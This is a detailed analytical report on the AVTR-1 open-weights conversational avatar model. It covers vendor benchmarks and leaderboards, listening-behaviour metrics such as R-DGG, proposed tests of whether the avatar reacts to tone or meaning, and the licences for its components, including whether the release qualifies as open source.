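|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Recorded conversations, about four minutes each | Live calls, one minute each | Finished clips made from a script |
| Judge | Software | The person on the call | Raters watching clips |
| Question | How close are the frames, movement and lips to real video? | Was that a real person? | Which clip is real? |
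| Part of the system under test | The face | Everything | The picture (voice held constant) |

Avatar 6 doesn't have to respond to a live caller, so it can spend longer on each frame. Griffin-Lite has to respond in real time but needs to be convincing for only a minute. Neither company's percentage can be converted into an FID, and a converted figure wouldn't help much. DeepTech深科技 reports that Griffin had the best FID of five systems when driven by audio alone, but FID depends on the real videos used for comparison, and that test did not use SI-184.

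There is some evidence that people find Griffin-Lite and Avatar 6 convincing, but none yet for AVTR-1. This lack of evidence doesn't show that people find AVTR-1 unconvincing.

### The leaderboard Avaturn asked for

At launch, Sherman called for a neutral leaderboard. The need for one is fairly obvious, because vendors nearly always win the tests they run or pay for.

*Avatar latency* (2026), a benchmark published by Anam, which sells live avatars, measures how quickly services connect. Anam's own avatar appears after a median of 2.76 seconds, ahead of Synthesia, HeyGen, Tavus and LemonSlice. Tavus takes 5.03 seconds in this test but advertises a latency of 134 milliseconds, which it calls the lowest on the market. The two Tavus figures can both be true because Anam measures from pressing "Start" to the first visible frame, while Tavus measures only the step from audio to video. Anam's benchmark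 doesn't include Avaturn or measure image quality.

Tavus also beat Anam in a study that Tavus commissioned from Avatar Arena (2026), which describes itself as a benchmarking programme for conversational avatars. Eighty people each called both companies' avatars, in random order and without knowing which was which. In each call, which typically lasted about two and a half minutes, the avatar helped the participant make up a story. Fifty people preferred Tavus and 30 preferred Anam. A gap this large would arise about 3% of the time if people had no real preference.

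The study is much better designed than a marketing demo, and the write-up states its limits, including who paid for it. But it compared complete products, each with its own language model and voice. When participants explained their choice, 8 of the 30 who preferred Anam mentioned how it looked, compared with 6 of the 50 who preferred Tavus. These small numbers are weak evidence that Tavus may have won more because of its conversation than its appearance. The study did not include AVTR-1.

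It isn't clear who owns Avatar Arena, or whether there is only one. The study names no parent organisation. HeyGen advertises Avatar 6 as "#1 on Avatar Arena" and links to a site called New Measure, without naming the other entrants. The developers of an open GitHub project, also called Avatar Arena, want to rank avatar platforms through blind side-by-side votes, as LMArena does for chatbots. That project is the closest of the three to what Sherman described, though it covers avatar generation in general, not specifically live conversation.

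Microsoft's *CVPR 2025 Photorealistic Avatar Challenge* had more academic backing. It provided a shared test set and a method for collecting human ratings, with separate tracks for real-time and slower systems. The challenge came before AVTR-1 and would have suited it badly, because entrants had to animate the upper body and hands.

The most relevant neutral test is *VideoFDB* (Mazumdar, Park and colleagues, 2026), from NVIDIA and the data company David AI. It uses 237 clips from real two-person video calls, each centred on one event, such as a laugh, an interruption or a pause for thought. One track tests whether a system understands the user's behaviour, and the other tests whether its own face and voice respond suitably. Developers submit their output and NVIDIA scores it.

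DeepTech深科技 gives the following results for the second track, on a scale from 0 to 5:

| Entrant | Overall | Matching the user's emotion | Suitable nonverbal cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 3.92 | 4.14 | 3.18 |
| Griffin-Lite | 3.83 | 4.40 | 2.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 with an Anam avatar | 2.80 | Not given | Not given |

Griffin-Lite's overall score is 37% higher than the next system's, which is probably the basis for Tavus's claim to be 37% ahead at "reacting in the moment". DeepTech深科技's list of systems does not include AVTR-1.

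Even a high rank on VideoFDB wouldn't show that an avatar's image quality is good. Mazumdar and colleagues use a language model as the judge and give it transcripts, timings and written captions of the sound and video. A caption such as "the woman smiles and nods" doesn't show whether her teeth are blurred or her lips lag slightly behind the sound. Griffin-Lite also outscores real people at matching emotions, which suggests that the judge rewards something a little different from normal human behaviour, perhaps reactions that are more obvious than most people's.

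AVTR-1 would still be an interesting entrant because its face receives the user's voice directly and doesn't have to wait for the voice agent. Mazumdar and colleagues found that existing combinations of a voice agent and an avatar couldn't produce nonverbal cues during the user's turn, and ran 2.8 to 3.5 seconds behind real people. Avaturn would have to choose a voice agent to enter with AVTR-1, and the score would measure the two together.

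A test of the faces alone would need to give every avatar the same portrait, voice agent and network connection, and use judges who don't know which system they are watching. Avaturn's streamer might make this practical for open-weights models, if Sherman is right that it accepts any of them as a drop-in replacement for AVTR-1. Testing Tavus or HeyGen in the same way would require the companies to open up their systems.

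## Whether the avatar responds to what it hears

In the Product Hunt launch thread, Sherman and Messina both described an eyebrow that lifts at the user's third word. Sherman attributed this to the user's tone ("because you sounded surprised at word three"), while Messina wrote that the meaning of the words warrants it. Messina's example was a user who tells an ordinary avatar "my mom died" and gets a blink, a nod and "oh, that's nice to hear".

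Neither of them gave a measurement. The listening tests in the September report support a weaker claim, that the avatar's movements depend slightly on the user's speech. Nobody has tested whether the avatar recognises surprise or anything else about the user's mood or meaning.

### The usual listening scores

Kravtsov and colleagues first scored the seven systems on SI-184 with four standard measures, using only frames in which the animated person was silent. They extracted the expression and head pose in each frame with EMOCA, a network that reconstructs a 3D face from a picture, and scored the two separately on each measure.

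- rPCC (residual Pearson correlation coefficient) compares how closely the two people's movements go together in the generated and recorded conversations. If a real listener's smiles have a correlation of 0.30 with the speaker's and the avatar's have 0.20, the discrepancy is 0.10. Zero is perfect.
- PFD (paired Fréchet distance) is like FID, but it compares the combined motion of speaker and listener instead of pictures. Zero is again perfect.
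- SID (Shannon index for diversity) groups the listener's movements into clusters and measures how evenly the listener uses them. An avatar with only two expressions would score low, and one that grimaced at random could score too high, so the best score is the one closest to real listeners.
- Variance measures how much the face or head moves over time. The best score is again the one closest to real listeners.

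The first table gives the two measures that compare speaker and listener.

| System | Receives the user's voice | rPCC, expression | rPCC, head | PFD, expression | PFD, head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVTR-1 | Yes | 0.083 | 0.140 | 25.98 | 6.417 |
| Avatar Forcing (modified) | Yes | 0.109 | 0.163 | 37.51 | 7.560 |
| DyStream | Yes | 0.128 | 0.141 | 40.87 | 7.598 |
| Ditto | No | 0.092 | 0.168 | 35.02 | 6.790 |
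| FLOAT | No | 0.117 | 0.132 | 34.09 | 4.753 |
| SoulX Lite | No | 0.077 | 0.149 | 25.67 | 6.501 |
| SoulX Pro | No | 0.071 | 0.129 | 24.26 | 5.418 |

AVTR-1 scores best of the three dyadic systems in every column, although it leads DyStream on head rPCC by only 0.001. But systems that never receive the user's voice take the top two places in all four columns. SoulX Pro, which was given only a silent audio track, beats AVTR-1 in all four.

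So an avatar can score well on these measures without responding to what it hears, because a face that blinks, shifts and half-smiles about as often as a real listener's will look right on average, whatever the other person is saying.

Chu and colleagues found the same thing with their 3D faces. The first stage of their model, running without sound, scored 6.45 on distance from real listeners' expressions. That is worse than the finished model's 4.3, but much better than the 10.8 and 13.1 of two competitors that received information about the other person.

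The other two measures show how varied the listeners are and how much they move:

| System | SID, expression | SID, head | Variance, expression | Variance, head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVTR-1 | 4.970 | 3.254 | 1.313 | 0.930 |
| Avatar Forcing (modified) | 4.749 | 3.848 | 1.213 | 2.099 |
| DyStream | 4.497 | 3.606 | 1.164 | 1.731 |
| Ditto | 5.006 | 3.253 | 1.604 | 1.386 |
| FLOAT | 4.322 | 2.961 | 1.007 | 0.843 |
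| SoulX Lite | 4.935 | 3.309 | 1.335 | 1.013 |
| SoulX Pro | 5.060 | 3.354 | 1.386 | 1.001 |
| Real listeners | 5.231 | 4.001 | 1.463 | 1.789 |

AVTR-1's expressions vary nearly as much as those of real listeners, but its head moves too little. Its head-pose variance is 0.930, which is 52% of the 1.789 measured for real listeners. Because variance is a squared quantity, this means its typical head movement is about 72% as wide as a real person's. Only FLOAT moves its head less. DyStream almost exactly matches real listeners, and Avatar Forcing moves its head a little too much.

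The stillness also appeared when Kravtsov and colleagues repeated the measurements with LivePortrait's motion extractor instead of EMOCA. AVTR-1's head variance was 48% of the real figure. With this extractor, AVTR-1 rose from third to second on head rPCC and expression PFD but fell from third to fourth on expression rPCC. A talking-head generator still came first on every rPCC and PFD score.

### Predicting the face from the voice

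To tell whether the avatar is responding to the user or just moving plausibly, Kravtsov and colleagues devised a measure called Reference-Based Directed Granger Gain (R-DGG). The economist Clive Granger proposed in 1969 that one series carries information about another if including it improves predictions made from the other's own past. R-DGG applies this idea by testing whether the user's recent speech helps predict the avatar's next frame.

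The calculation has four steps:

1. Predict the listener's face in each frame from the listener's own motion and speech over the previous four seconds, together with the speaker's motion over the same period. Square the errors and add them up to get $E_{\text{without}}$.
2. Make the same prediction with the speaker's speech as an extra input, which gives $E_{\text{with}}$.
3. Take the natural logarithm of the ratio. This is the gain from adding speech:

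$$g = \ln\frac{E_{\text{without}}}{E_{\text{with}}}$$

4. Shift the speaker's speech and motion in time by at least four seconds, so that they no longer match what the listener was doing, and repeat the calculation. Do this 100 times and subtract the average gain:

$$\text{R-DGG} = g - \frac{1}{100}\sum_{k=1}^{100} g_k$$

The last step is necessary because the regressions are fitted and scored on the same frames, so any extra input, even a useless one, tends to reduce the error a little. Suppose adding speech to the regression reduces the error from 1,000 to 990, a gain of 0.010. If speech from the wrong moments gives an average gain of 0.007, only the remaining 0.003 is evidence that the timing of the speech mattered.

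The first step includes the speaker's motion because a listener may just be mirroring a smile. This makes the test strict for AVTR-1, which has no camera. If a user laughs and the avatar smiles at the sound, the user's facial motion will predict part of that smile in step 1, and R-DGG will measure only what the voice adds to that prediction.

Kravtsov and colleagues learned a single set of "reference projections", which are weighted combinations of the speaker's speech features that best predict how recorded human listeners move. They learned a second set for the speaker's motion, and used both sets to score every system, because choosing features separately for each system would in effect have set a different standard of responding for each one. To keep the test fair, they always learned the projections from different people than those they scored.

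An avatar therefore scores well mainly by reacting to the same things in speech that real listeners react to. An avatar that reacted consistently but strangely, for example by squinting at every "s" sound, could score close to zero.

The data come from 1,457 stretches of listening, 3.46 hours in total, in 177 of the 184 videos. In each stretch the listener is silent for at least four seconds and the speaker talks at least once. Every scored frame needs four seconds of history from the same stretch, which leaves about 1.8 hours of frames to predict.

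### The scores

Kravtsov and colleagues required R-DGG to pass two kinds of check before they interpreted the results. Recorded listeners, who could hear the speaker, had to score above zero. Talking-head generators couldn't be responding to the speaker, and neither could real listeners whose motion the researchers had paired with a speaker from a different conversation, so the intervals for both groups had to include zero.

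The scores below are in ten-thousandths of a nat, the unit used with natural logarithms. Frames from the same person aren't independent, so the researchers estimated the 95% intervals by resampling participants rather than frames, 20,000 times.

| Listener | R-DGG | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded listeners | 0.72 | 0.32 to 1.12 |
| AVTR-1 | 0.57 | 0.19 to 0.98 |
| DyStream | 0.48 | 0.06 to 0.93 |
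| Avatar Forcing (modified) | 0.32 | 0.07 to 0.56 |
| SoulX Pro | 0.18 | −0.34 to 0.58 |
| Ditto | 0.06 | −0.20 to 0.31 |
| FLOAT | 0.01 | −0.33 to 0.42 |
| SoulX Lite | −0.22 | −0.54 to 0.21 |
| Recorded listeners, wrong speaker | −0.11 | −0.56 to 0.45 |

R-DGG passes both checks, and all three dyadic systems have intervals above zero. This is the best published evidence that the user's voice affects what AVTR-1 does while it listens. Avaturn deserves credit for publishing it next to a table in which AVTR-1 scores worse than systems that can't listen.

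A positive score doesn't by itself show that the speech caused the movement. If a door slams, the speaker may gasp and the listener may flinch, and the gasp will seem to predict the flinch without having caused it. This mainly affects the scores of the recorded people. AVTR-1 received only the two audio tracks, and the talking-head generators, which received the self-audio track, scored near zero. AVTR-1's score therefore most likely reflects the influence of the other-audio track on its motion.

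Kravtsov and colleagues point out that the table can't be used to rank the dyadic systems, because their intervals overlap. AVTR-1's score of 0.57 is 79% of the human score of 0.72, but even if the human score were exact, AVTR-1's interval would run from 26% to 136% of it. The ratio is therefore too uncertain to show how responsive AVTR-1 is compared with a person. A higher score also isn't necessarily better. An avatar that nodded mechanically at every pause might be more predictable from speech than any human, and so score higher.

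In the comparison with the talking-head generators, AVTR-1's score is clearly above zero and SoulX Pro's isn't. That doesn't establish a difference between the two, because SoulX Pro's interval reaches 0.58. AVTR-1 and Avatar Forcing differ by only 0.14. All the systems animated the same people, so the researchers could have resampled the difference between each pair of systems directly, but they don't report doing so.

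Avatar Forcing may also have been at a disadvantage, because it normally takes the user's facial motion as well as their voice, and the report mentions giving it only the voice. Even if it did receive the facial motion, R-DGG would have removed any response that this motion could explain.

### Fifty-seven parts in a million

A score of 0.57 ten-thousandths of a nat is a very small number. It means that the user's speech, at its true timing, reduces the prediction error by about 0.006%:

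$$1 - e^{-0.000057} \approx 0.000057$$

Adding the speech reduces the total error by 0.0057% for the avatar and by 0.0072% for recorded human listeners.

Real people do react to what they hear, so the tiny figure must come partly from the way the test works. The regression already includes the listener's face from 40 milliseconds earlier. Once an eyebrow has started to rise, the last few frames predict most of the rest of its rise, so speech improves the prediction mainly at the start. The test also averages over every frame, including long stretches with nothing to react to. Much of the remaining error probably comes from blinks, fidgets and face-tracking errors, which information about the speaker could not predict.

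The test was also linear, so it could miss reactions that don't follow the same simple pattern each time. For example, a linear regression may not detect the responses of a listener who smiles at one joke and groans at the next.

R-DGG measures how predictable the motion is, not how large the reactions look, so a small score is compatible both with reactions that a user would notice and with reactions too faint or rare to notice. The comparison with real listeners shows only that AVTR-1's dependence on speech is detectable and may be about as strong as a real listener's.

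### Surprise at the third word

R-DGG wasn't designed to test the launch claims, and several of its features make it a poor guide to them.

The 126 numbers that describe the listener's face and head all go into one total, and the eyebrows are not scored separately. AVTR-1's score could therefore come from nods, smiles or blinks. It could also come partly from the lips twitching in time with the user's voice, which Avaturn added the audio gate to prevent.

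R-DGG also measures timing loosely, since it can credit a reaction that comes up to four seconds after the sound. When Kravtsov and colleagues shifted the speaker's features earlier and later, the gain changed for the real listeners and the dyadic systems but stayed roughly flat for the others. This fits the main result, but they didn't calculate intervals for each offset and decline to read reaction times from the peaks. In live use, the streamer would delay any reaction by about another half second.

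The first four seconds of each stretch of silence serve only as history and aren't scored. People usually start talking soon after the other person stops, so the third word of a user's turn would normally fall within those four seconds.

Most importantly, depending on speech isn't the same as recognising an emotion in it. Gedeus, Good and colleagues (2026), in *TANDE*, built an avatar that shows the difference neatly. It nods about every seven seconds while the user is talking, with some random variation. The nods depend on the user's speech, because the timer runs only during it, but the avatar would nod in just the same way at a wedding announcement and a cancer diagnosis. (The researchers did this on purpose, to study nodding separately from content.)

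Sherman's version of the claim is still plausible, because AVTR-1 receives the sound of the user's voice. Liao, Suh and colleagues (2026) found in *GLARE* that tone of voice helps a model choose a reaction. They scored generated listeners on six reactions, including surprise, by checking whether the same kind of reaction occurred at about the same time in the real recording. When they added a measure of the speaker's changes in tone, the score for surprise rose from 0.381 to 0.448, where 1 is perfect.

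The effect on timing was mixed. Surprised reactions overlapped slightly better with the real ones, but a penalty that counts early reactions more heavily than late ones rose for all six kinds of reaction. Liao and colleagues suspect that a model relying on tone reacts too quickly, because a change in tone doesn't determine when a listener should respond.

### What it takes to follow meaning

Messina's version is much harder to believe, because AVTR-1 receives only the last few seconds of audio and no transcript. Chu and colleagues list the lack of semantic understanding as a limitation of their audio-driven model. Their avatar reacts mainly to cues such as rhythm and emphasis, so its nods can't reflect agreement with what was said.

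A listening avatar that misses the speaker's meaning can react inappropriately, which is worse than looking blank. *Facial Expression Generation Aligned with Human Preference for Natural Dyadic Interaction* (2026) gives an example in which an earlier system smiles at a speaker who is discussing a serious subject involving people who "weren't sober". Training the paper's own model on human preferences raised its appropriateness rating from 3.2 to 4.5 out of 5.

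*MindFlow* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a multimodal language model, which AVTR-1 lacks, to follow the conversation. Every 1.5 seconds, the model picks one of eight emotions for the avatar, such as happy, sad or surprised. A faster network then animates the face from the two voices and the current emotion.

The emotions helped modestly. On recorded listeners, the average squared error of the expressions was 0.36 with random emotions, 0.32 with one correct emotion per sentence, and 0.30 with the language model's ongoing choices of emotion.

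The system needs 59 GB of graphics memory, far more than any gaming card has. It also reacts late, because the language model processes sound in 1.5-second pieces and takes 1.38 seconds on each. Its choice of emotion therefore arrives between 1.4 and 2.9 seconds after the words that prompted it. Chen and colleagues tried shorter pieces, which made the reactions seem better synchronised but the choice of emotion less accurate.

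AVTR-1 could still have learned something about words. HuBERT's features distinguish speech sounds, and a network trained on 926 hours of conversation might pick up a few common phrases that make people smile, but that would be much less than understanding what a user means.

### What people notice

No published study asks people to judge AVTR-1's listening. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 cover other listening avatars:

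| Study | Who judged | Result for listening |
|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | 25 people comparing pairs of videos | 80% and 91% of choices favoured their model's reactions over those of two competitors |
| Weng and colleagues | 11 people rating videos from 1 to 5 | 4.14 for naturalness, against 3.86 for the next best |
| MindFlow | 24 evaluations comparing videos | Its model came first for naturalness and fit |
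| GLARE | 23 people judging 165 reactions | They judged 89% appropriate and 94% plausibly timed |

The figures from Weng and colleagues are for whole-frame video, and some of the other models' clips came from their developers' demos. All four studies were small, and each tested its researchers' own model.

Like rPCC and PFD, they may also give a listener credit for responding when it only looks natural. *Evaluating gesture generation in a large-scale open challenge* (2023), a paper from the organisers of a series of contests for gesture-generating systems, describes this problem in an earlier contest. When people rated how well gestures suited the speech, natural-looking motion unrelated to the speech scored higher than every entry. The raters were apparently judging how human the motion looked instead.

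The organisers then changed the method so that viewers compared two clips with motion from the same source, one in which the motion belonged to the speech and one in which it didn't. Every piece of motion appeared once in each role, so a consistent preference for the matched clips had to come from the fit with the speech, not from how human the motion looked. In the following contest, *The GENEA Challenge 2023* (2023), the organisers used a similar control to test whether an avatar's movements suited the other person in the conversation. The best of the 12 entries was barely above chance. Those systems moved whole bodies and are now three years old, but the result shows that an avatar can easily look convincing without responding to the other person.

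A demo can make an avatar seem responsive when its movements match the speech only by chance. Suppose an avatar raises its eyebrows at random, about once every ten seconds, and a viewer is impressed by any rise within a second after a surprised word. Each surprised word would have about a 10% chance of a match, so a demo with five of them would have about a 40% chance of at least one match.

What the avatar says in reply may also influence the impression. *Listening and Mirroring* (2026) describes an experiment with an AI counsellor in virtual reality that could copy the user's nonverbal behaviour. How empathetic people found it depended mostly on whether its answers addressed what they had said, and less on the copying. Gedeus and colleagues likewise found no significant difference in rapport, empathy or engagement between an avatar that only nodded and one that also said "mhm". They tested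 only 36 young adults, so they could have missed a small effect.

If AVTR-1's voice agent says "I'm so sorry about your mother," users may well remember the face as showing understanding while they spoke, even if it did nothing until the reply began.

### A test that would settle it

The weights are public, so anyone with a suitable graphics card could check Sherman's claim. An actor could record "You found what in the attic while we were away?" twice, once sounding astonished on the word "what" and once in a flat voice. The tester would give AVTR-1 each recording as the user's voice, with the same photo, preceding motion and starting noise, then repeat the comparison with a hundred different noise samples.

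AVTR-1 outputs brow coordinates, so the tester wouldn't need a face tracker. If the brow rises higher on average in the astonished version, the actor's delivery must be the cause, because nothing else has changed. If the difference appears before the word "away", Sherman is right that the avatar doesn't wait for the sentence to end. A third run with the user's voice muted would show how much the brow moves when the avatar can't hear the user.

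A test of Messina's claim should keep the tone the same while changing the meaning. For example, "My mum died on Sunday" and "My mum dined on Sunday" differ by a single consonant. If AVTR-1 consistently produced sadder faces for the sad sentences across several dozen such pairs, all spoken in the same flat voice, it would have to be responding to something in the words.

These tests should cover complete live sessions as well as the model alone, because a reaction that arrives half a second late may line up with the wrong word.

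Researchers could test whether people notice by adapting the method of the gesture contests. Viewers would see the same clip of AVTR-1 listening, shown beside each of two speakers, and choose which speaker it was listening to. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. If viewers' true accuracy were 60%, about 200 independent judgements would usually be enough to distinguish it from guessing. Clips of real listeners would show how well people can do the task, and viewers should score 50% on clips from SoulX Pro.

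Liao and colleagues check this more quickly with software. They have marked more than 5,000 moments of surprise in the Seamless Interaction recordings, which also supplied SI-184, and they plan to release the annotations and code. Their retrained version of DyStream scored 0.373 for surprise on these recordings, and their own model scored 0.409. If a model produced as many surprised reactions as the real listeners did, a score of 0.373 would mean that about 37% of its reactions matched theirs.

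AVTR-1's score would be informative only when compared with the score of a generator that doesn't receive the user's voice, and Liao and colleagues didn't include one. Without that comparison, a score of 0.4 could again come from a face that looks surprised about as often as people do, regardless of what the user says.

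## What the licences allow

A university researcher with a suitable graphics card could run all the listening tests proposed above without paying Avaturn. A business that wants to charge people to talk to an AVTR-1 avatar needs a separate licence to use two components of the standard installation, one of which is Avaturn's own streamer.

### Which terms apply to which part

Avaturn sets out most of the terms on the model card:

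| Part | Licence | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|
| Motion generator weights, default portraits and backgrounds | AVTR-1 Community License | Free below $10 million in annual revenue; by agreement with Avaturn from $10 million up |
| Streamer | PolyForm Noncommercial License 1.0.0 | Only with a separate licence from Avaturn, whatever the revenue |
| HuBERT, MODNet and the plugin for warping | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
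| LivePortrait's networks | MIT, in files that the Ditto project repackaged under Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| InsightFace's face detector and landmark model | Non-commercial research only | Only with a licence from InsightFace |
| Renderer code | Not named | Unclear |

Apache 2.0 and MIT are permissive licences. They let anyone use, change and sell the software, as long as copies keep the copyright and licence notices. The audio encoder's licensing is slightly unclear, because Avaturn retrained HuBERT and the model card doesn't distinguish Avaturn's version from the original. This makes no difference to a small company, but a large one should probably ask Avaturn about it.

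The $10 million limit applies to all of a company's revenue, not just its income from avatars. A supermarket chain with $50 million in sales would need an agreement even if it used its avatar only to help shoppers find products. On Product Hunt, Messina described the limit as $10 million in "ARR", or annual recurring revenue, which usually means subscriptions. A firm with $4 million in subscriptions and $8 million in consulting fees would be under the limit as Messina described it, but its total revenue of $12 million would exceed Avaturn's limit.

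PolyForm Project's *PolyForm Noncommercial License 1.0.0* (2019) permits use of the streamer for any noncommercial purpose, and any use by a charity, school, public research organisation or government body, however it is funded. A tax office, for example, could run the streamer on its website free of charge. Hobby projects are allowed only "without any anticipated commercial application", which seems to rule out a founder's weekend prototype of a product. Someone who breaks the terms for the first time has 32 days from a written notice to correct the breach before losing the licence.

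The table lists no licence for the renderer code. Avaturn doesn't name one on the model card, and in the September report Kravtsov and colleagues write only that the parts have "component-specific licenses". The card describes the streamer as "separately licensed", which suggests that the rest of the GitHub repository has different terms, perhaps the Community License. LivePortrait's MIT licence lets Avaturn put its own terms on the code it added, so it doesn't tell us which terms apply to the renderer as a whole. Publishing code on GitHub doesn't automatically give others the right to use it, so a business should check the repository's licence file before building on the renderer.

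The terms do not appear to have changed since May. The licence section was the same on 26 May and 8 June, and the outside developer who published precompiled engines on Hugging Face still listed them under the Community License at the end of August.

### The model that finds the face

AVTR-1 finds the face in the photo with two pre-trained models from InsightFace, a face-analysis project and company. One is a detector called SCRFD, and the other locates 106 facial landmarks.

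InsightFace's code has an MIT licence, but its models don't. According to InsightFace's *Face Recognition Model Licensing*, commercial users need a separate licence, which can cover anything from one product to a whole company. InsightFace's *Enterprise Face & Person AI* is stricter than Avaturn's summary, limiting free use of the models to "non-commercial academic research". Read literally, that excludes animating a portrait for fun, though the same page describes the free option as suitable for "non-commercial projects".

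LivePortrait has the same problem. Its licence notice also advises commercial users to replace InsightFace's detection models.

Avaturn promised on the May model card that "a future release will do this swap" and suggested MediaPipe, Google's open-source toolkit, as a replacement. There is no evidence that Avaturn has made the swap. In the September report, Kravtsov and colleagues describe a face detector and two landmark models but do not name them or mention a replacement.

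A developer could probably make the change without Avaturn. ComfyOnline's *ComfyUI LivePortraitKJ* describes another LivePortrait project that offers MediaPipe as an alternative to InsightFace because of the licence. In that project, MediaPipe is a bit worse at detecting faces and can't use the graphics card on Windows, but it is much faster than InsightFace on an ordinary processor. Neither drawback should matter much for AVTR-1, which detects the face once per portrait and works best with a clear, near-frontal face.

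The motion generator shouldn't need retraining either. Avaturn used landmarks from a whole-body pose estimator to position the face crops in its training data, so the generator never relied on InsightFace's exact crop. The developer would still have to convert MediaPipe's landmarks into the crop that LivePortrait expects, and check that the head is the right size and in the right place.

### A company with $5 million in revenue

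Suppose a company with $5 million in annual revenue wants to sell job interview practice with an avatar that plays the recruiter.

It may use these parts in the paid service:

- the motion generator, and Avaturn's default portraits and backgrounds, subject to the Community License's list of prohibited uses
- HuBERT, MODNet, the warping plugin and LivePortrait's networks, with their notices.

It must replace these parts or get a licence for them:

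- the InsightFace models, with MediaPipe or a commercial licence from InsightFace
- the streamer, with its own software or a Streamer Commercial License from Avaturn.

The company also has to find out the licence terms for the renderer code. If they were noncommercial, it would have to write its own renderer as well.

The streamer is the expensive part to replace, because the company would need its own code to cut speech into windows, handle interruptions and keep sound and picture together. Kravtsov and colleagues describe their scheduling rules in enough detail to give a programmer a good start, and copyright protects their code but not the rules. (Patents are a separate matter.) The model card gives an email address for licensing but no prices, so the company can't tell in advance whether writing a streamer would be cheaper than buying a licence. It could also avoid the problem by paying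 for Avaturn's hosted service.

A company developing a product to sell would need to sort out its licences before even a trial run. Avaturn's quick-start instructions install the streamer and use InsightFace's models, and the company would struggle to call its testing noncommercial.

If the company's revenue grew by 50% a year, it would reach $11.25 million after two years, and the company would have to negotiate again, this time for a Commercial Use Agreement for the weights. By then its product would depend on the weights, so it would be wise to ask about the price at the start.

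Sherman's launch post on Product Hunt doesn't mention that businesses need a licence for the streamer. It describes AVTR-1 as "free for personal, research, and any commercial use under $10M in annual revenue". This follows the words "Open weights", so it could be read as covering only the weights, in which case it is accurate. But the post also lists the streamer as "included" and calls it "the open infrastructure layer for real-time avatars". Messina listed the weights, streamer, synchronisation layer and avatars together and incorrectly wrote that "it's all free" for businesses under the revenue limit.

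The correct terms were on Avaturn's model card that same day for anyone who clicked through. But a founder who read only the launch post would have been misled about the streamer and would not have learned about InsightFace.

Some commercial users can do without the streamer. A commenter who makes finance videos for YouTube wrote on Product Hunt that per-minute fees had made avatars unaffordable. Videos made from a script don't need live delivery, so this person could feed recordings straight to the renderer. They would still have to deal with the InsightFace models and the renderer's licence.

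### Is AVTR-1 open source?

Avaturn calls AVTR-1 "open source" on Product Hunt and, since June at the latest, in the first line of the model card. The usual reference for that term is a list of ten criteria from the Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit that approves software licences. The table applies these criteria, as given in *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006), to the model card's terms for the weights and to the streamer's PolyForm licence.

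| Criterion | Weights | Streamer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Anyone may sell or give away copies | No, large companies need an agreement to sell | No, only for noncommercial purposes |
| 2. Source code is available | Doesn't translate directly to weights | Yes |
| 3. Anyone may change it and share the result | Within the same limits | For noncommercial purposes |
| 4. Any protection of the author's original code still allows modified versions | No conflict | No conflict |
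| 5. No discrimination against people or groups | No, because of the revenue limit | No, schools and charities have rights that companies lack |
| 6. No discrimination against fields of use | No, because of the prohibited uses | No, because of the ban on business use |
| 7. Everyone who gets a copy has the same rights, with no extra licence | No, large companies need one for commercial use | Yes, for the noncommercial rights |
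| 8. Rights don't depend on a particular product | No conflict | No conflict |
| 9. No restrictions on other software | No conflict | No conflict |
| 10. No dependence on a particular technology | No conflict | No conflict |

A licence must meet all ten criteria, so neither qualifies as open source. The streamer's licence most clearly fails the sixth, since the OSI gives a ban on using a program in a business as an example of a forbidden restriction.

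Open-source criteria for software fit neural networks badly because nobody writes the weights by hand. The Open Source Initiative therefore has a separate Open Source AI Definition. It requires the freedom to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose, along with three things that make modification practical. The same requirements apply to weights released on their own, so Avaturn couldn't meet the definition by calling only the weights open source.

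| Requirement | AVTR-1 |
|---|---|
| Use for any purpose without asking permission | No, because of the revenue limit and prohibited uses |
| Study how it works | Largely, from the weights, the code and a detailed report |
| Modify and share for any purpose | Only within the licences' limits |
| Detailed information about the training data | Partly: the filters but not the sources |
| Complete code for training and running the system, under approved licences | No, the streamer's licence doesn't qualify, and Avaturn doesn't list training code among the parts it released |
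| Parameters under approved terms | Available, but the terms don't qualify |

The definition does not require Avaturn to publish its training videos. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* explains that developers can't legally share some data, such as medical records, and may describe it instead. For publicly available data, the developer has to say where others can obtain it, which Avaturn hasn't done. Avaturn could fill most of this gap by listing the 1,472 videos that its annotators selected.

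The OSI doesn't certify individual systems, so it won't rule on AVTR-1. Volunteers tested existing models against the definition, and Pythia and OLMo were among those that passed. Llama 2, Grok and Mixtral failed because they lacked required components, had incompatible terms, or both. AVTR-1 would fail for both reasons.

AVTR-1 wouldn't qualify as open source even if it were ordinary software, because its licences include a ban on business use and a revenue limit. That conclusion doesn't depend on how much training data an open-source model should come with, which people still disagree about. Some critics think the OSI asks for too little. Avaturn could reply that many people in AI use "open source" for any model they can download.

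The phrase "open weights" in the launch title is accurate. The streamer is "source-available", meaning that anyone can read the code but not everyone may use it. Under Avaturn's published terms, the only open-source parts of AVTR-1 are those originally made by others.

### Why Avaturn released it

Sherman told a Product Hunt commenter that Avaturn released AVTR-1 openly mainly because open source "moves faster" and because the market for live avatars could be ten times bigger if developers had a good enough model. Sherman added that Avaturn decided to spread the model widely after seeing the benchmark results and how people engaged with it. In another reply, Sherman wrote that outside contributions would speed up the model's development.

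The precompiled engines and Windows plugin are small examples of this working. Outsiders will find it harder to contribute to the model itself because they don't have Avaturn's data. Avaturn Live's Hugging Face profile, *Real-time AI avatars for live conversations*, listed no public datasets in early June.

The licence lets a competitor study the streamer's code, but the competitor needs a separate licence to run the streamer in a service it sells. This is more restrictive than Sherman's statement suggests, which was that Avaturn released the streamer "so our competitors can use it for better streaming".

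The terms also suit Avaturn's business, though Sherman didn't offer this as a reason. Small companies can build on the weights for free, and they become potential customers when they pass $10 million, need the streamer, or no longer want to run their own graphics cards.

### What users gain from having the files

The most obvious gain is that someone who runs AVTR-1 pays no per-minute fee to an avatar company. Once they own a suitable graphics card, an hour of experiments costs little beyond electricity. Most live conversations also need a paid voice agent, so they cost more than the "$0" in the launch post.

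Developers who have the files can also create their own characters, change how strongly the user's voice influences the face, or connect a voice agent that Avaturn doesn't support. If Avaturn changes or shuts down its hosted service, a downloaded copy will still run. A closed service might offer some of these options, but the provider would decide which ones and for how long.

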